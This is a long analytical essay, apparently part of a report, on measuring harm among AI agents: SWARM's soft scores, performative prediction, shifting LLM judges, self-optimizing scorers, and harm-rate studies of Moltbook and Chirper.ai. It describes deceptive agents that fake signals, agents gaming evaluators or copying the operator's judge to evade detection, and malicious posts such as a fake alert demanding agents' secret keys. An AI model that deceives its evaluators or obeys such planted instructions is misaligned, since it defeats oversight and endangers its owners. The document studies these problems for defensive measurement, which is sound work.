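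The results best fit a limit of 0.80 on the harm probability. Honest agents average 0.258, so dancers at 0.20 would have lowered the overall rate, and dancers at 0.35 could not have raised it to 0.353. Dancers at 0.80 would have raised it that far if they accounted for about 18% of accepted interactions and everyone else averaged 0.258. A limit of 0.80 is very loose. In the strict scenario, raising it from 0.65 to 0.80 changed neither welfare nor the toxicity rate. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about a badly chosen limit than about yes-or-no rules.

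Soft labels help here because the average harm probability would still be high even if an operator who counted frozen agents might see no problem. A charge that rises steadily with the harm probability would also remove the boundary. Neither the average nor the charge helps against the deceptive agent, which falsifies the signals themselves.

The other evidence comes from a simulated agent that optimizes itself to save money. Over 20 epochs and 579 interactions, it passed through phases that Aiersilan and Savitt call farming, drifting and degraded, and cut its costs by 98%.

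| Measure | Type | Detected the decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Hard | No |
| Benchmark pass rate | Hard | No |
| Trend in toxicity rate | Soft | Yes |
| Quality gap | Soft | Yes |
| Variance in quality | Soft | Yes |
| Shift in the distribution of quality | Soft | Yes |

Aiersilan and Savitt write that each of the four soft measures detected the decline independently. If all of them come from *p*, as the toxicity rate and quality gap do, they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The hard and soft measures also differ in more than their use of probabilities, because the hard ones count passes against a fixed standard while at least two of the soft ones track change. A chart of average rework per job might have revealed the decline without any probabilities. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for agents that hadn't declined.

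The soft measures could detect this agent because its signals got worse. If a seller saved money by switching to the kind of model that wrote the wrong contract summary, and clients kept accepting its work, all four measures could miss the change.

### Scores that change what they predict

A score can change outcomes even if nobody is trying to game it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

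Their framework starts from D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with settings θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on cases from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the cases it produces, so retraining on those cases leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk.

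Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can be different models, and their formula also fits a marketplace. Suppose half of all hires go to sellers with good records and half to sellers with bad ones. Without published scores, 70% of the first group's hires and 30% of the second's are beneficial. Publishing scores widens the gap, because high-scoring sellers attract clients who write clear instructions and low-scoring sellers get rushed jobs. If the label is 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, let the true share for the first group be 0.7 + 0.25θ, with the mirror image for the second. The average squared error is then:

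| Model | θ | Label for good records | True share | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before publication | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

Retraining moves the label from 0.70 to 0.75, then to 0.7625, approaching the stable value of 0.77. The stable model is calibrated, but the optimal model has a lower error even though it exaggerates, because its labels push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. The optimal model also raises the harm rate among sellers with bad records from 70% to 80%. An operator who compares scoring models only by their error on live data could therefore choose the one that does the most harm to those sellers' clients.

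Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and a small change to the model changes the cases only slightly. Strong gaming can violate the last condition. Suppose the true share is instead 0.7 − 1.5θ, because sellers with good records get careless once good records earn high scores. The first model's label of 0.70 lowers the true share to 0.40. If the model can't treat a good record as a bad sign, retraining makes it ignore records, and everyone gets a label of 0.50. Sellers then stop exploiting their records, the true share returns to 0.70, and the cycle repeats.

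The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same cases. Agents that remember earlier rounds could violate this assumption, because a seller that has learned to fake engagement may do so again as soon as engagement counts.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) examines how to detect this kind of drift in a stream of data. A marketplace operator could test for it directly by hiding the score for a random share of hires and comparing outcomes. The difference would measure how buyers' use of the score affects outcomes. The test would miss sellers who fake signals on every hire, whether or not the buyer sees the score. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) makes a similar distinction between settings where a model changes only the outcomes and settings where it also changes the features it uses.

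### When the operator replaces the scoring model

A new scoring model can suddenly change the toxicity rate. Suppose the old automated verifier accepted every summary immediately, and a new one rejects each summary once before accepting it. For the contract summary without rework, SWARM's formula would raise the harm probability from 0.17 to 0.21. That increase of 0.04 is larger than the 0.027 drop in the toxicity rate from a lower freeze limit in SWARM's runs. An operator who changed the verifier and lowered the freeze limit in the same week could wrongly conclude that the lower limit had increased the toxicity rate.

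Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of replacing AI judges. They gave old and new versions of three open models the same machine-learning research proposals. People often assume that newer judges are stricter, but two of the three new versions were more lenient on average:

| Replacement | Average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
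|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The Mistral average hides a much bigger failure, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It replaced 59% of the old selection, not far from the 70% or so that picking 30% of proposals at random would have replaced. An operator who read the judge's explanations would have seen nothing wrong, because the model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed even separated good proposals from flawed ones.

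Zhang and Yang match each kind of failure with a response. If every score has moved by a similar amount and the ranking is unchanged, the operator can recalibrate. If some proposals have changed rank, no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, so the operator has to score the old cases again. If nearly everything gets the same score, the operator should not use the new judge for that task. They propose about 200 test calls to identify the kind of failure. They set the decision thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the best evidence for the rule is that it correctly diagnosed two pairs of commercial models tested later.

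### Scoring models that improve themselves

Some scoring models now change without an operator deciding to replace them. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that rewrites its own prompt after reviewing its mistakes. The classifier was used to find symptoms in 400 clinical notes, half for development and half for validation. The rarest symptom, brain fog after Covid, appeared in 3% of notes.

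In two of the seven rounds, the classifier found none of the brain fog cases in the validation notes, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. A classifier that always answers "no" would be 97% accurate. If 3% of a marketplace's hires were harmful, a harm model could also be 97% accurate without detecting any of them.

The hospital's summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says the system found that it could raise its scores by becoming more conservative. The paper suggests a different explanation. The system had separate targets for the share of cases it caught and the share of healthy notes it cleared, rather than a target for accuracy, and it overcorrected as it switched between them. With only about six brain fog cases in each half of the data, a single note changes the share caught by about 17 percentage points, so the problem looks more like a lack of positive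 examples than gaming.

Adding a second agent to steer the process made the brain fog results worse. Its best prompt had an F1 score of 0.47 on the development notes and 0 on the validation notes. Choosing the round with the best development score at the end avoided the collapse. But this method chose the first round for all three symptoms, so it worked by discarding every later attempt at improvement.

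Other researchers let the scoring model change along with the agents it scores. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a fixed evaluator becomes unreliable as agents move away from its training data, but an evaluator and agents that adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcuts if no outside evidence corrects them.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) limits this danger by changing the evaluator only at set times. In one experiment, AI agents write scientific papers and an AI reviewer scores them. The reviewer stays fixed during each period, and a candidate replaces it only if the candidate better predicts human decisions on a separate set of papers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

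The acceptance rate for the agents' papers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel's reviewers were also AIs and could share the same preferences. The coding results are stronger evidence because they come from software tests. The coding agent passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed without an evolving reviewer.

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tied an evolving measure to ten reference items. When they removed the safeguards based on those items, the measure collapsed into a detector that detected nothing meaningful. Even with the safeguards, agents learned to game the scoring rules for written reports. An independent judge detected the gaming, and adding or repairing one detector fixed the problem. Ten items can help prevent a collapse, but they are far too few to estimate a harm rate. A measure that gets nine of ten right could have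 a true accuracy from about 60% to 98%.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest protection is a fixed reference set of hires, which the operator pays lawyers to check once and then uses to test every new scoring model. The set has to resemble real hires. On Zhang and Yang's reference set, which included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, Gemma's new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, compared with 0.11 on the general pool. The set should also be large and varied. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with people 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

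A fixed set of old hires also can't show how agents adapt later. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes how a judge that has passed such a check can lose its value once the systems it evaluates start using it. Suppose 30% of a seller's summaries are wrong, and the operator's judge rejects 90% of the wrong ones and accepts 90% of the correct ones. The seller starts running the same judge and delivers only the summaries it accepts. If the judge always gives the same summary the same verdict, the share of delivered summaries that are wrong falls from 30% to about 4.5%, but the operator's judge now accepts every summary delivered, including the wrong ones.

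The operator would then record no harm. Correcting that figure with the judge's old error rates gives −12.5%, an impossible value, so the operator can at least tell that those rates no longer apply. Dietz argues that sellers can copy almost any automated safeguard into their own systems, and recommends collecting new human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle.

Random hand checks of current hires provide those judgments. They can reveal adaptation and changes in the mix, and sellers can't prepare for them because they don't know which hires will be checked. But the checks are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 10% to 15%, the operator needs about 680 checks in each period. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 checks per period, which at an hour each would occupy two lawyers for roughly a year.

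Checking more of the hires with high values of *p* would make deceptive agents easier to find, but the operator would then need to adjust for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. The operator could also plant a few jobs that no honest agent can complete, like the case that exposed the agent with the answer key. This would take few resources, but it would catch only agents that claim success on impossible work.

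Recalibrating the labels on these new checks can make the total accurate again without making it possible to tell good sellers from bad. Suppose an honest seller and a deceptive seller produce identical signals, but 90% of the honest seller's hires are beneficial and only 10% of the deceptive seller's are. If they do equal amounts of work, the calibrated label for both is 0.5. The honest seller scores 0.5 instead of 0.9 because of the other's conduct, and may leave the market as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model. The operator can prevent this only by finding a signal that separates the two.

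Each recalibration also makes earlier scores incomparable with later ones, so the operator has to rescore the March hires before comparing their toxicity rate with October's. Iacob and colleagues limit this rescoring by spacing their updates further and further apart. If each update comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring all earlier records at every update takes at most two million rescorings for a million evaluations, compared with about 500 billion if everything is rescored after each evaluation.

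Revising the definition of harm takes more work than rescoring alone, because lawyers also have to judge the reference hires again under the new definition. The operator can then report the harm rate under both definitions for the same months, so that readers don't mistake the revision for a change in what the agents did.

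## Harm rates measured on social networks of AI agents

Aiersilan and Savitt decided how their simulated agents would behave. Researchers can also study AI agents on two public websites, Moltbook and Chirper.ai. Moltbook is a Reddit-style network whose agents follow instruction files from the platform. Three studies estimated that 18% to 28% of its content was harmful. On Chirper.ai, researchers have mostly examined whether agents that encounter toxic language use more of it.

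Moltbook opened on January 27, 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised in October) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. On Chirper.ai, which dates from 2023, a person describes a character in a prompt, and the site runs it as an agent that posts, comments, follows other agents and likes their posts.

### Who writes the posts

People can post on Moltbook, although it is meant only for agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key, the password a program uses to reach the site, could post as any registered agent. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counts about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per person. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether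 an agent or a person had written a post.

Most registered agents never posted, so this ratio doesn't show who wrote the content. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 12,684 agents that had created a post or a community by the end of January.

Researchers have used the timing of posts to look for human authors, with ambiguous results. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, and inferred that people run most agents interactively. *The Moltbook Illusion* treats irregular timing as a sign of human intervention. According to Complex, it traced three of six viral phenomena to accounts with irregular timing and none to a clearly autonomous agent. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, and attributed it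 to scripts that work in bursts. The busiest of these agents had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too short for a person working by hand.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook by the security company 10a Labs, argues that the dispute over who writes the posts doesn't affect its findings, because an attack is just as dangerous whoever wrote it. That is right for an agent that might obey a malicious post. However, harm rates on Moltbook describe what appears on the site and only partly show how often autonomous agents do harm, because a person may have typed a post or told the agent what to write.

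### What the studies counted

Jiang and colleagues sorted posts into five levels. "Safe" posts carry no risk, and "edgy" ones are ironic or mildly provocative "without harm". The three harmful levels are "toxic" (insults, harassment and hate speech), "manipulative" (such as fear appeals and demands for obedience) and "malicious" (such as scams and attempts to steal passwords). Zerhoudi and colleagues adopted this scale. 10a Labs used nearly the same definitions but had no "edgy" level.

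Zhang and colleagues instead searched for keywords and patterns related to safety. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) also differed from the earlier studies. It looked for propaganda, which it defines as a deliberate attempt to shape a group's attitudes or behavior with rhetorical techniques.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Items labelled | Method | Human check | Result |
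|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | January 27–31 | 44,376 posts | GPT-5.2 | 381 posts | 18.6% harmful |
| 10a Labs | January 28–February 13 | 228,684 posts | Language model | About 400 posts | 18.28% harmful |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27–March 9 | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments | Similarity to Jiang and colleagues' labelled posts | None reported for the new labels | 27.6% harmful |
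| Zhang and colleagues | January 28–February 5 | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Keywords and patterns | None reported | 28.7% of posts safety-related, about 4% of content attacks |
| Jose and colleagues | Up to March 5 | 673,127 posts | GPT-4o-mini | 800 posts | 6.3% propaganda |

The 18.6% for Jiang and colleagues is the combined share of posts at their three harmful levels. Jose and colleagues cite the same study as finding 27% of posts harmful, but that figure includes the "edgy" posts.

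The 28.7% from Zhang and colleagues is the share of posts that matched their keywords on consciousness, ethics and protection against attacks, not a harm rate. A post warning others about a scam would count. The share reached 88% in a community for creative projects and 74% in one for sport, which suggests that the keywords are too common to identify safety topics reliably. Their separate search for attacks is closer to a measure of harm, but it has trouble with mixed cases. One of their examples is both a bug report and instructions for an attack, because it describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it.

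Human checks of the labels varied in quality. In a trial on 100 posts, Jiang and colleagues' two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44 for the level of harm. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.) After they discussed the difficult cases, rewrote the definitions and labelled the same posts again, kappa rose to 0.75. It was 0.71 on the remaining posts.

GPT-5.2 then matched the human labels 91.86% of the time on 381 randomly chosen posts. This is less impressive if it refers to the level of harm, because a model that always answered "safe" would be right about 73% of the time. The sample would also contain only about five malicious posts, too few to show how well GPT-5.2 recognises them.

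Jose and colleagues did a better check, in which two experts independently labelled 800 posts, half of them to test the propaganda label. On propaganda, the model agreed with each expert (kappas of 0.64 and 0.67) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.66).

### One account's effect on the totals

Jiang and colleagues reported that 66.71% of posts were harmful in the hour that began at 16:00 UTC on January 31. They suggest that agents in a busy crowd enter a "frenzy" in which individual judgment declines, as psychologists have described in people.

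10a Labs documents a simpler cause for the peak. At 16:06, an account called Hackerclaw posted 4,999 copies of one message within a minute, asking for "Karma for Karma" and ending with "AI Agents United – No more humans". Jiang and colleagues also found these posts, in a separate search for near-duplicates, and counted 4,535 copies. There were only about 7,500 posts in the whole hour. 10a Labs thinks that a single operator probably controlled Hackerclaw and a second account that posted similar messages, in which case one person with a script caused the peak.

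This hour accounts for 4,995 of the 8,244 harmful posts in Jiang and colleagues' data. Without it, the share of harmful posts falls from 18.6% to 8.8%.

The flood also distorts the comparison between topics. Jiang and colleagues report toxic language in 30% of posts that express abstract viewpoints. Outside the peak hour, there are only 647 toxic posts across all topics and about 6,000 viewpoint posts. Even if all 647 expressed viewpoints, the toxic share would be at most 11%. The flood probably affected the human check as well, since a random sample of 381 posts would contain about 39 copies of Hackerclaw's message. GPT-5.2's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how it labelled that one message.

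Excluding floods of posts changes 10a Labs' overall harm rate less because its data cover a longer period. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns, both on January 31, totalling 7,179 posts. If its model labelled all of those posts harmful, excluding them lowers the rate from 18.28% to 15.6%. Excluding the floods therefore widens the gap between the two studies' estimates, from 18.6% and 18.28% to roughly 9% and 16%.

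Jiang and colleagues also report that busier hours had a larger share of harmful posts, with a correlation of 0.769. The rank correlation, which a single extreme hour barely affects, is almost the same, so the flood doesn't explain the pattern. Moltbook's growth might explain it, because most of the quiet hours came from the first days, when agents were mainly introducing themselves. The site had 39 posts on January 28 and 37,420 on January 31. Comparing busy and quiet hours on the same day would help separate the effect of crowding from the change in what agents discussed.

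The 4,999 copies may not amount to 4,999 harms, because some may have had no readers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 45.8% of Moltbook posts received neither a comment nor an upvote. A post that no agent reads isn't an interaction in SWARM's sense. Counting each distinct message once would stop one script from dominating the rate, but it would also treat a scam sent to thousands of agents like a scam sent to one. Weighting posts by the number of agents that read them would be better, if the operator has that figure.

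Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, ran an emotion classifier on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and found that anger was the strongest emotion in only 63. Jiang and colleagues, however, had found 4,634 posts with toxic language in the first five days alone. Both results can be right if most of the toxic posts were copies of Hackerclaw's slogan, which contains no insults and includes a call for agents to "do good". Emotion is also a poor guide to harm because a harmful post, such as a request for passwords, can be polite.

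### Manipulative and malicious posts

The three studies that use similar scales differ most in how they divide the harmful content:

| Level | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.01% | 81.72% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.41% | No such level | 33.3% |
| Toxic language | 10.44% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.71% | 12.88% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.43% | 1.48% | 7.2% |
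| Harmful, total | 18.6% | 18.28% | 27.6% |

(10a Labs' total includes 0.22% of posts that its model called harmful without choosing a level.)

"Manipulative" is the most common harmful level in the two bigger studies, making up 70% of the harmful posts in 10a Labs' data and 63% of the harmful items in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. It is also the level that 10a Labs' reviewers disputed most often, and the company warns that the label may be too broad. One post from Jiang and colleagues is hard to label because it is worded as a threat but is quite possibly a joke. It invites agents to join the "Church of MEOWL" and promises that "holders shall be spared" when Skynet, the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films, rises.

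The total harm rate depends heavily on such judgments. If half of the posts 10a Labs labeled manipulative were harmless, the rate would be 11.8%, and if all of them were, it would be 5.4%.

The malicious posts are easier to recognise. One poses as a system alert and tells agents to reply with their secret keys within ten minutes or lose their connection permanently. Another offers a "hospital gateway" that agents can join by running a single command, which downloads and runs unknown code on their owners' computers. A security expert at 10a Labs reviewed the posts its model had flagged as malicious, so 1.48% is the best-supported figure in the table. The review would catch false alarms but not malicious posts the model had missed.

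A post correctly labeled malicious may not have hurt anyone. 10a Labs did not try to measure whether agents obeyed the instructions in such posts. Zhang and colleagues come closest, by analyzing replies to attack posts. They classed 4.9% of replies as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17.0% as philosophical discussion of the attack. These percentages don't measure how many agents ran the commands, because an agent can write a compliant reply without running the command, or run it without replying.

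Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 7.2% of content is malicious, about five times as high as the other two figures, but their tables are inconsistent. The overall count is 179,136 malicious items, while multiplying each topic's malicious share by its number of items and summing the results gives about 241,000, or 9.6%.

### How nearest-centroid labelling can inflate a rare class

Zerhoudi and colleagues had too many posts and comments to send each one to a large language model, so they started with the 44,376 posts that Jiang and colleagues had already labelled. They turned each of these posts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They grouped the posts at each level into 20 clusters and calculated each cluster's centre, or *centroid*. Each new post or comment got the label of the most similar centroid.

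Each level has 20 centroids, regardless of how many posts it contains. There were 32,399 safe posts and 633 malicious ones, so a safe centroid represents about 1,620 posts on average and a malicious one about 32. The nearest-centroid search does not account for this difference, so in effect it treats malicious posts as being as common as safe ones.

A simplified case with one centroid per class shows how much this can matter. Suppose each post has a score for how much it resembles a scam. Scores average 0 for safe posts and 3 for malicious ones, each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.4% of posts are malicious. The method labels a post malicious if its score is above 1.5, halfway between the two centroids. About 93% of malicious posts score above 1.5, but so do about 7% of safe ones. The method would therefore label 7.9% of posts malicious, and five in six of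 those would be safe.

A cutoff of 2.9 minimises the number of wrong labels and would give a share of 0.9%. Averaging correct soft labels would give the true share, 1.4%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Malicious posts on Moltbook often mention wallets, tokens and security, so an ordinary post about a wallet could easily be closest to a malicious centroid. In their breakdown by topic, 48% of economic content is malicious and only 0.22% of political content is safe, compared with 6.34% and 39.74% in Jiang and colleagues' data.

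But the method doesn't inflate every rare class. It also used 20 centroids for each topic, yet the share of political items fell from 1.41% in the original posts to 0.3%. The result depends on where the centroids lie as well as how many there are. The equal numbers of centroids are a reason to suspect that the 7.2% figure is too high, but only a check of the labels could confirm it.

The original labels are also weaker than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. They write that two human experts independently annotated the 44,376 posts and that GPT-5.1 validated the result. According to Jiang and colleagues, people labelled only 381 posts and GPT-5.2 labelled the full set. The dataset's download page, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (2026), also describes all 44,376 posts as "GPT-5.2-annotated". The 27.6% is therefore two steps removed from human judgment, and any mistakes GPT-5.2 made on the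 original posts could spread to thousands of new items.

Those posts also differ from the material Zerhoudi and colleagues applied them to. They all date from Moltbook's first five days, while the new data cover 40 days. They also include no comments, which make up 84% of the new items. Of the examples of toxic language, 86% come from the hour of Hackerclaw's flood, so the method may have had few distinct examples of insults to learn from.

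### Separating the sample from the method

Classifier error doesn't explain the whole gap between 10a Labs' 18.28% and Zerhoudi and colleagues' 27.6%, because the two studies labelled different material. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered more than three additional weeks, during which Moltbook changed its rules and cryptocurrency posts surged. They also labelled a filtered subset, less than a third of the posts and comments they had collected. Harm may actually have been more common in the material they labelled.

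Running both labelling methods on the same posts would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the material. If the centroid method labelled 22% of 10a Labs' posts harmful, for example, the difference in method would account for 3.7 points of the 9.3-point gap, and the difference in material for the other 5.6. Researchers should also run 10a Labs' model on a random sample of Zerhoudi and colleagues' items, because the two methods might disagree more about comments than about posts.

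An easier test needs only the public data. Zerhoudi and colleagues could calculate the centroids from half of Jiang and colleagues' posts and use them to label the other half. If the method labeled 7% of those posts malicious when GPT-5.2 had labeled 1.4% malicious, it would clearly be inflating the rate. All copies of a repeated message would have to go into the same half, or the method would appear more accurate than it is.

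People would have to judge a sample without seeing the models' labels to establish which method is right, because neither test would show this. 10a Labs' reviewers started from the labels, which makes it easier to agree with the labels. Malicious posts are rare, so the sample should include a fixed number from each level, including the safe one. By judging 200 of the items that the centroid method labeled malicious, reviewers could estimate the share that really are malicious to within about 7 percentage points.

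The concentration of harm may matter more to an operator than the exact total. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute 20.5% of all harmful items to ten of 30,528 authors. The largest produced 22,447 harmful items, and its comments were nearly identical to one another. Removing ten accounts is much easier than moderating thousands, and the operator could first check a few hundred items from each by hand.

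### Whether toxic language spreads between agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues also checked whether comments had the same label as the posts they answered. The labels matched for 61.0% of safe comments, but only 29.8% of toxic comments and 19.9% of malicious ones. They concluded that commenters often bring harmful content into harmless threads.

Harmful comments are far more common under harmful posts than chance would predict, although most appear under other kinds of posts. About 3% of all items are toxic, so if comments had nothing to do with the posts above them, about 3% of toxic comments would be under toxic posts. The actual share is about ten times as high. Malicious comments appear under malicious posts at nearly three times the chance rate, and safe comments appear under safe posts at only about one and a half times the chance rate. These chance rates assume that posts and comments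 have similar shares of each label.

*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) studied this pattern in detail on Chirper.ai. The study collected 10.42 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents and kept the roughly 8 million in English. The agents ran on models that are now old. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%.

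Coppolillo and colleagues used a classifier called Detoxify to give texts from Chirper.ai a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They counted a text as toxic if its score was above the 90th percentile, so about 10% of texts would count as toxic however toxic the agents' language was overall. This cut-off is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, but it can't provide a harm rate for Chirper.ai. They report that their findings were the same with a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

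The researchers could not observe what agents read, so they defined exposure as the posts an agent replied to. The more posts an agent had answered, the more likely it was to have written a toxic reply, and this probability approached 100% by about 150 posts. The probability was higher for exposure to toxic posts than for exposure to other posts. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered was enough on its own to predict whether it had ever written a toxic reply with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for always predicting "yes".

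Much of this would happen even if toxic posts had no influence. If every reply had a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever it answered, the chance that an agent had written at least one toxic reply would be 40% after 10 replies, 92% after 50 and over 99.9% after 150. Exposure here means replying, so an agent with more exposure has had more opportunities to write a toxic reply. The correlations between agents' totals also suggest that activity is the main factor. The number of toxic posts an agent answered correlated more strongly with its number of non-toxic replies (0.957) than with its number of toxic ones (0.749).

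Differences in how active agents are could even explain why toxic posts appear to have a stronger effect than non-toxic ones. If about a tenth of posts are toxic, an agent that has answered ten toxic posts has typically answered about 100 posts in all, while an agent that has answered ten non-toxic posts has answered about 11. If the analysis counts toxic replies to any post, the first agent has had nine times as many chances to write a toxic reply.

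Agents also choose which posts to answer. An agent with a quarrelsome character may both seek out quarrels and write insults, without the quarrels causing the insults. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts and interactions from Chirper.ai and found homophily, the tendency to associate with similar others. It also found signs of social influence, so both processes may be occurring.

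Coppolillo and colleagues tried to rule out the agents' instructions as the cause of toxic replies. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the prompts of agents that wrote toxic replies both to toxic posts and to other posts, and about 68% of these agents had no explicit instruction to be toxic. Explicit instructions are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of these agents, but a prompt could still produce toxic language without asking for it, for example by describing a bitter film critic. The evidence on the strength of exposure is also mixed. Posts in the top 5% for toxicity had no significantly greater effect than those in the next 5%, although one might expect the most toxic posts to provoke more toxic replies if exposure were the cause.

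Finally, Coppolillo and colleagues distinguish reactive agents from spontaneous ones with two rates:

influence-driven rate = toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts answered

spontaneous rate = toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all toxic replies

The influence-driven and spontaneous rates have a correlation of −0.81, and the paper presents this as evidence that agents tend to be one type or the other. Part of the correlation comes from the formulas, because each toxic reply to a toxic post raises the influence-driven rate and lowers the spontaneous rate. Suppose two agents each reply to ten toxic posts and write five toxic replies to ordinary posts. If one of the first agent's replies to the toxic posts is toxic, and five of the second agent's are, their influence-driven rates are 0.1 and 0.5. Their spontaneous rates are 0.83 and 0.5, although both wrote the same number of unprovoked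 toxic replies.

The audit shows that operators can predict which agents will write toxic replies without access to the agents' prompts or models, which helps them decide which agents to monitor. It can't show whether hiding toxic posts would reduce toxic replies. Researchers could first compare each agent's replies to toxic posts with its replies to other posts, which would remove differences in character and activity between agents. Some topics might still attract both toxic posts and toxic replies. An experiment could remove that problem too, and would be easier with AI agents than with people because researchers could make two copies of an agent with the same prompt and memory. They could show one copy a toxic post and the other a polite post that makes the same point, then compare the replies.

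## Whether the score captures conduct or classification

The harm rates for Moltbook and Chirper.ai count texts that a classifier put into a category. Such a rate can fall because agents behave better, or because the same behavior ends up in a different category. The same objection applies to SWARM's *p*:

1. An operator computes the score from signals that somebody chose.
2. Those signals reflect a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of good and bad behavior that the designers had in mind.
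3. Agents can change their conduct without changing the signals, and the signals without changing their conduct.
4. A change in the score therefore need not be a change in conduct.

The claims about signals and taxonomy are hard to dispute. SWARM's designers chose five signals and left out price. When a Moltbook post fit several of 10a Labs' harm categories, 10a Labs put it in the most severe one. A different rule would have produced different counts from the same posts.

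The conclusion also follows, but it is weak because it doesn't establish how often a change in the score reflects conduct. If signals failed to match conduct in only one hire in 10,000, an operator could ignore the problem. The objection matters only if mismatches are frequent or if agents and operators can cause them.

### A score that recovers the agent's type

Aiersilan and Savitt give each scripted agent a type, and the type determines the signals. Honest agents, for example, make more task progress than opportunistic ones and need less rework. Because *p* comes from these signals, it partly recovers the assigned type.

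The score distinguishes some agent types very well. If engagement is the same for both and neither has any rejections, a random interaction with an honest agent gets a higher *p* than one with an opportunistic agent about 94% of the time. This shows only that the formula preserves a difference the researchers wrote into its inputs, though the same result with real agents would be impressive evidence that the score works. The wide gap between honest and adversarial agents, which Aiersilan and Savitt cite as a sign that their results don't depend on the exact weights, was also written into the inputs.

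The score can't distinguish between agents that produce the same signals. A deceptive agent can reach *p* = 0.77 without doing any work, and an honest agent that is stuck on a hard problem and sends friendly updates would produce the same signals. In the simulation, the two differ only in the name of their type.

The paper describes no step in the simulation that determines whether an interaction was actually harmful. The scripted runs therefore contain no record of harm apart from the score, so they can't show how often the score differs from the actual harm. SWARM's project page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, already calls one result, the purity paradox, a measurement artifact.

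A simple fix would be for the simulation to first decide whether each interaction is harmful, with a different probability for each type, and then draw the signals. Researchers could then compare *p* with the true value to see which kinds of conduct it misses. The results would still depend on how they connected signals to harm, so this would test the formula under stated assumptions, not in a real market.

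### Cautious wording

An agent's type doesn't fix the signals when the agents are language models, but wording can still affect the score. In SWARM's runs with Claude models, agents whose prompts stressed safety had slightly higher toxicity rates than the others. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to the agents' cautious language about monitoring, which the rule-based scorer rated lower on cooperation.

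Even a small penalty for cautious wording can raise the measured harm. The contract summary that the planner sent back once had a harm probability of 0.27. If cooperation marks enter the formula as engagement, and cautious wording lowers that signal from 0.3 to 0, the harm probability rises to 0.29. An operator who told every agent to be careful could therefore see the toxicity rate rise even though no agent's work had got worse.

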